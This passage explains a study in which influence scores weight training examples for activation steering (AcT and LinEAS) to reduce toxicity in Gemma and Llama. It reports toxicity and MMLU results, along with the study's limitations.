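Here $\hat{\mathcal{I}}_m$ is example $m$'s influence score in one layer, rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. Suppose three examples have scores of 1.22, 0 and −1.22 and activations of 5, 3 and 1. With $\tau = 1$, the weights are about 0.72, 0.21 and 0.06, and the weighted average activation is about 4.3, compared with an unweighted average of 3.

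Dixon and colleagues added these weights to two existing steering methods, AcT and LinEAS, and used the weighted methods to make two models, Gemma and Llama, less toxic. Another language model classified 34% of Gemma's unsteered texts and 27% of Llama's as toxic. The table also gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, to show whether steering damaged the models.

| Model and method | Toxic texts, equal weights | Toxic texts, influence weights | MMLU, equal weights | MMLU, influence weights |
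|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, AcT | 8.3% | 3.1% | 52.4% | 43.8% |
| Gemma, LinEAS | 9.5% | 1.8% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Llama, AcT | 25.7% | 17.7% | 51.7% | 27.6% |
| Llama, LinEAS | 10.1% | 5.2% | 55.4% | 55.4% |

With LinEAS, influence weights reduced toxicity without lowering MMLU accuracy. With AcT, they left Llama's accuracy barely above the 25% that guessing would give. Results were also mixed when Dixon and colleagues steered the models towards objects such as balloons or churches. Influence weights raised LinEAS's success rate on Llama from 29% to 42%, but lowered AcT's from 25% to 3%.

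Dixon and colleagues found that the influence scores pick out examples that express a theme and not just certain words, and they attribute this to the curvature in the scores. The scores did rank examples differently from a measure that uses only activations and takes less compute, with rank correlations of 0.32 and 0.50. However, the researchers did not steer the models with weights from that measure, so any method that favours a few strong examples might have worked as well.
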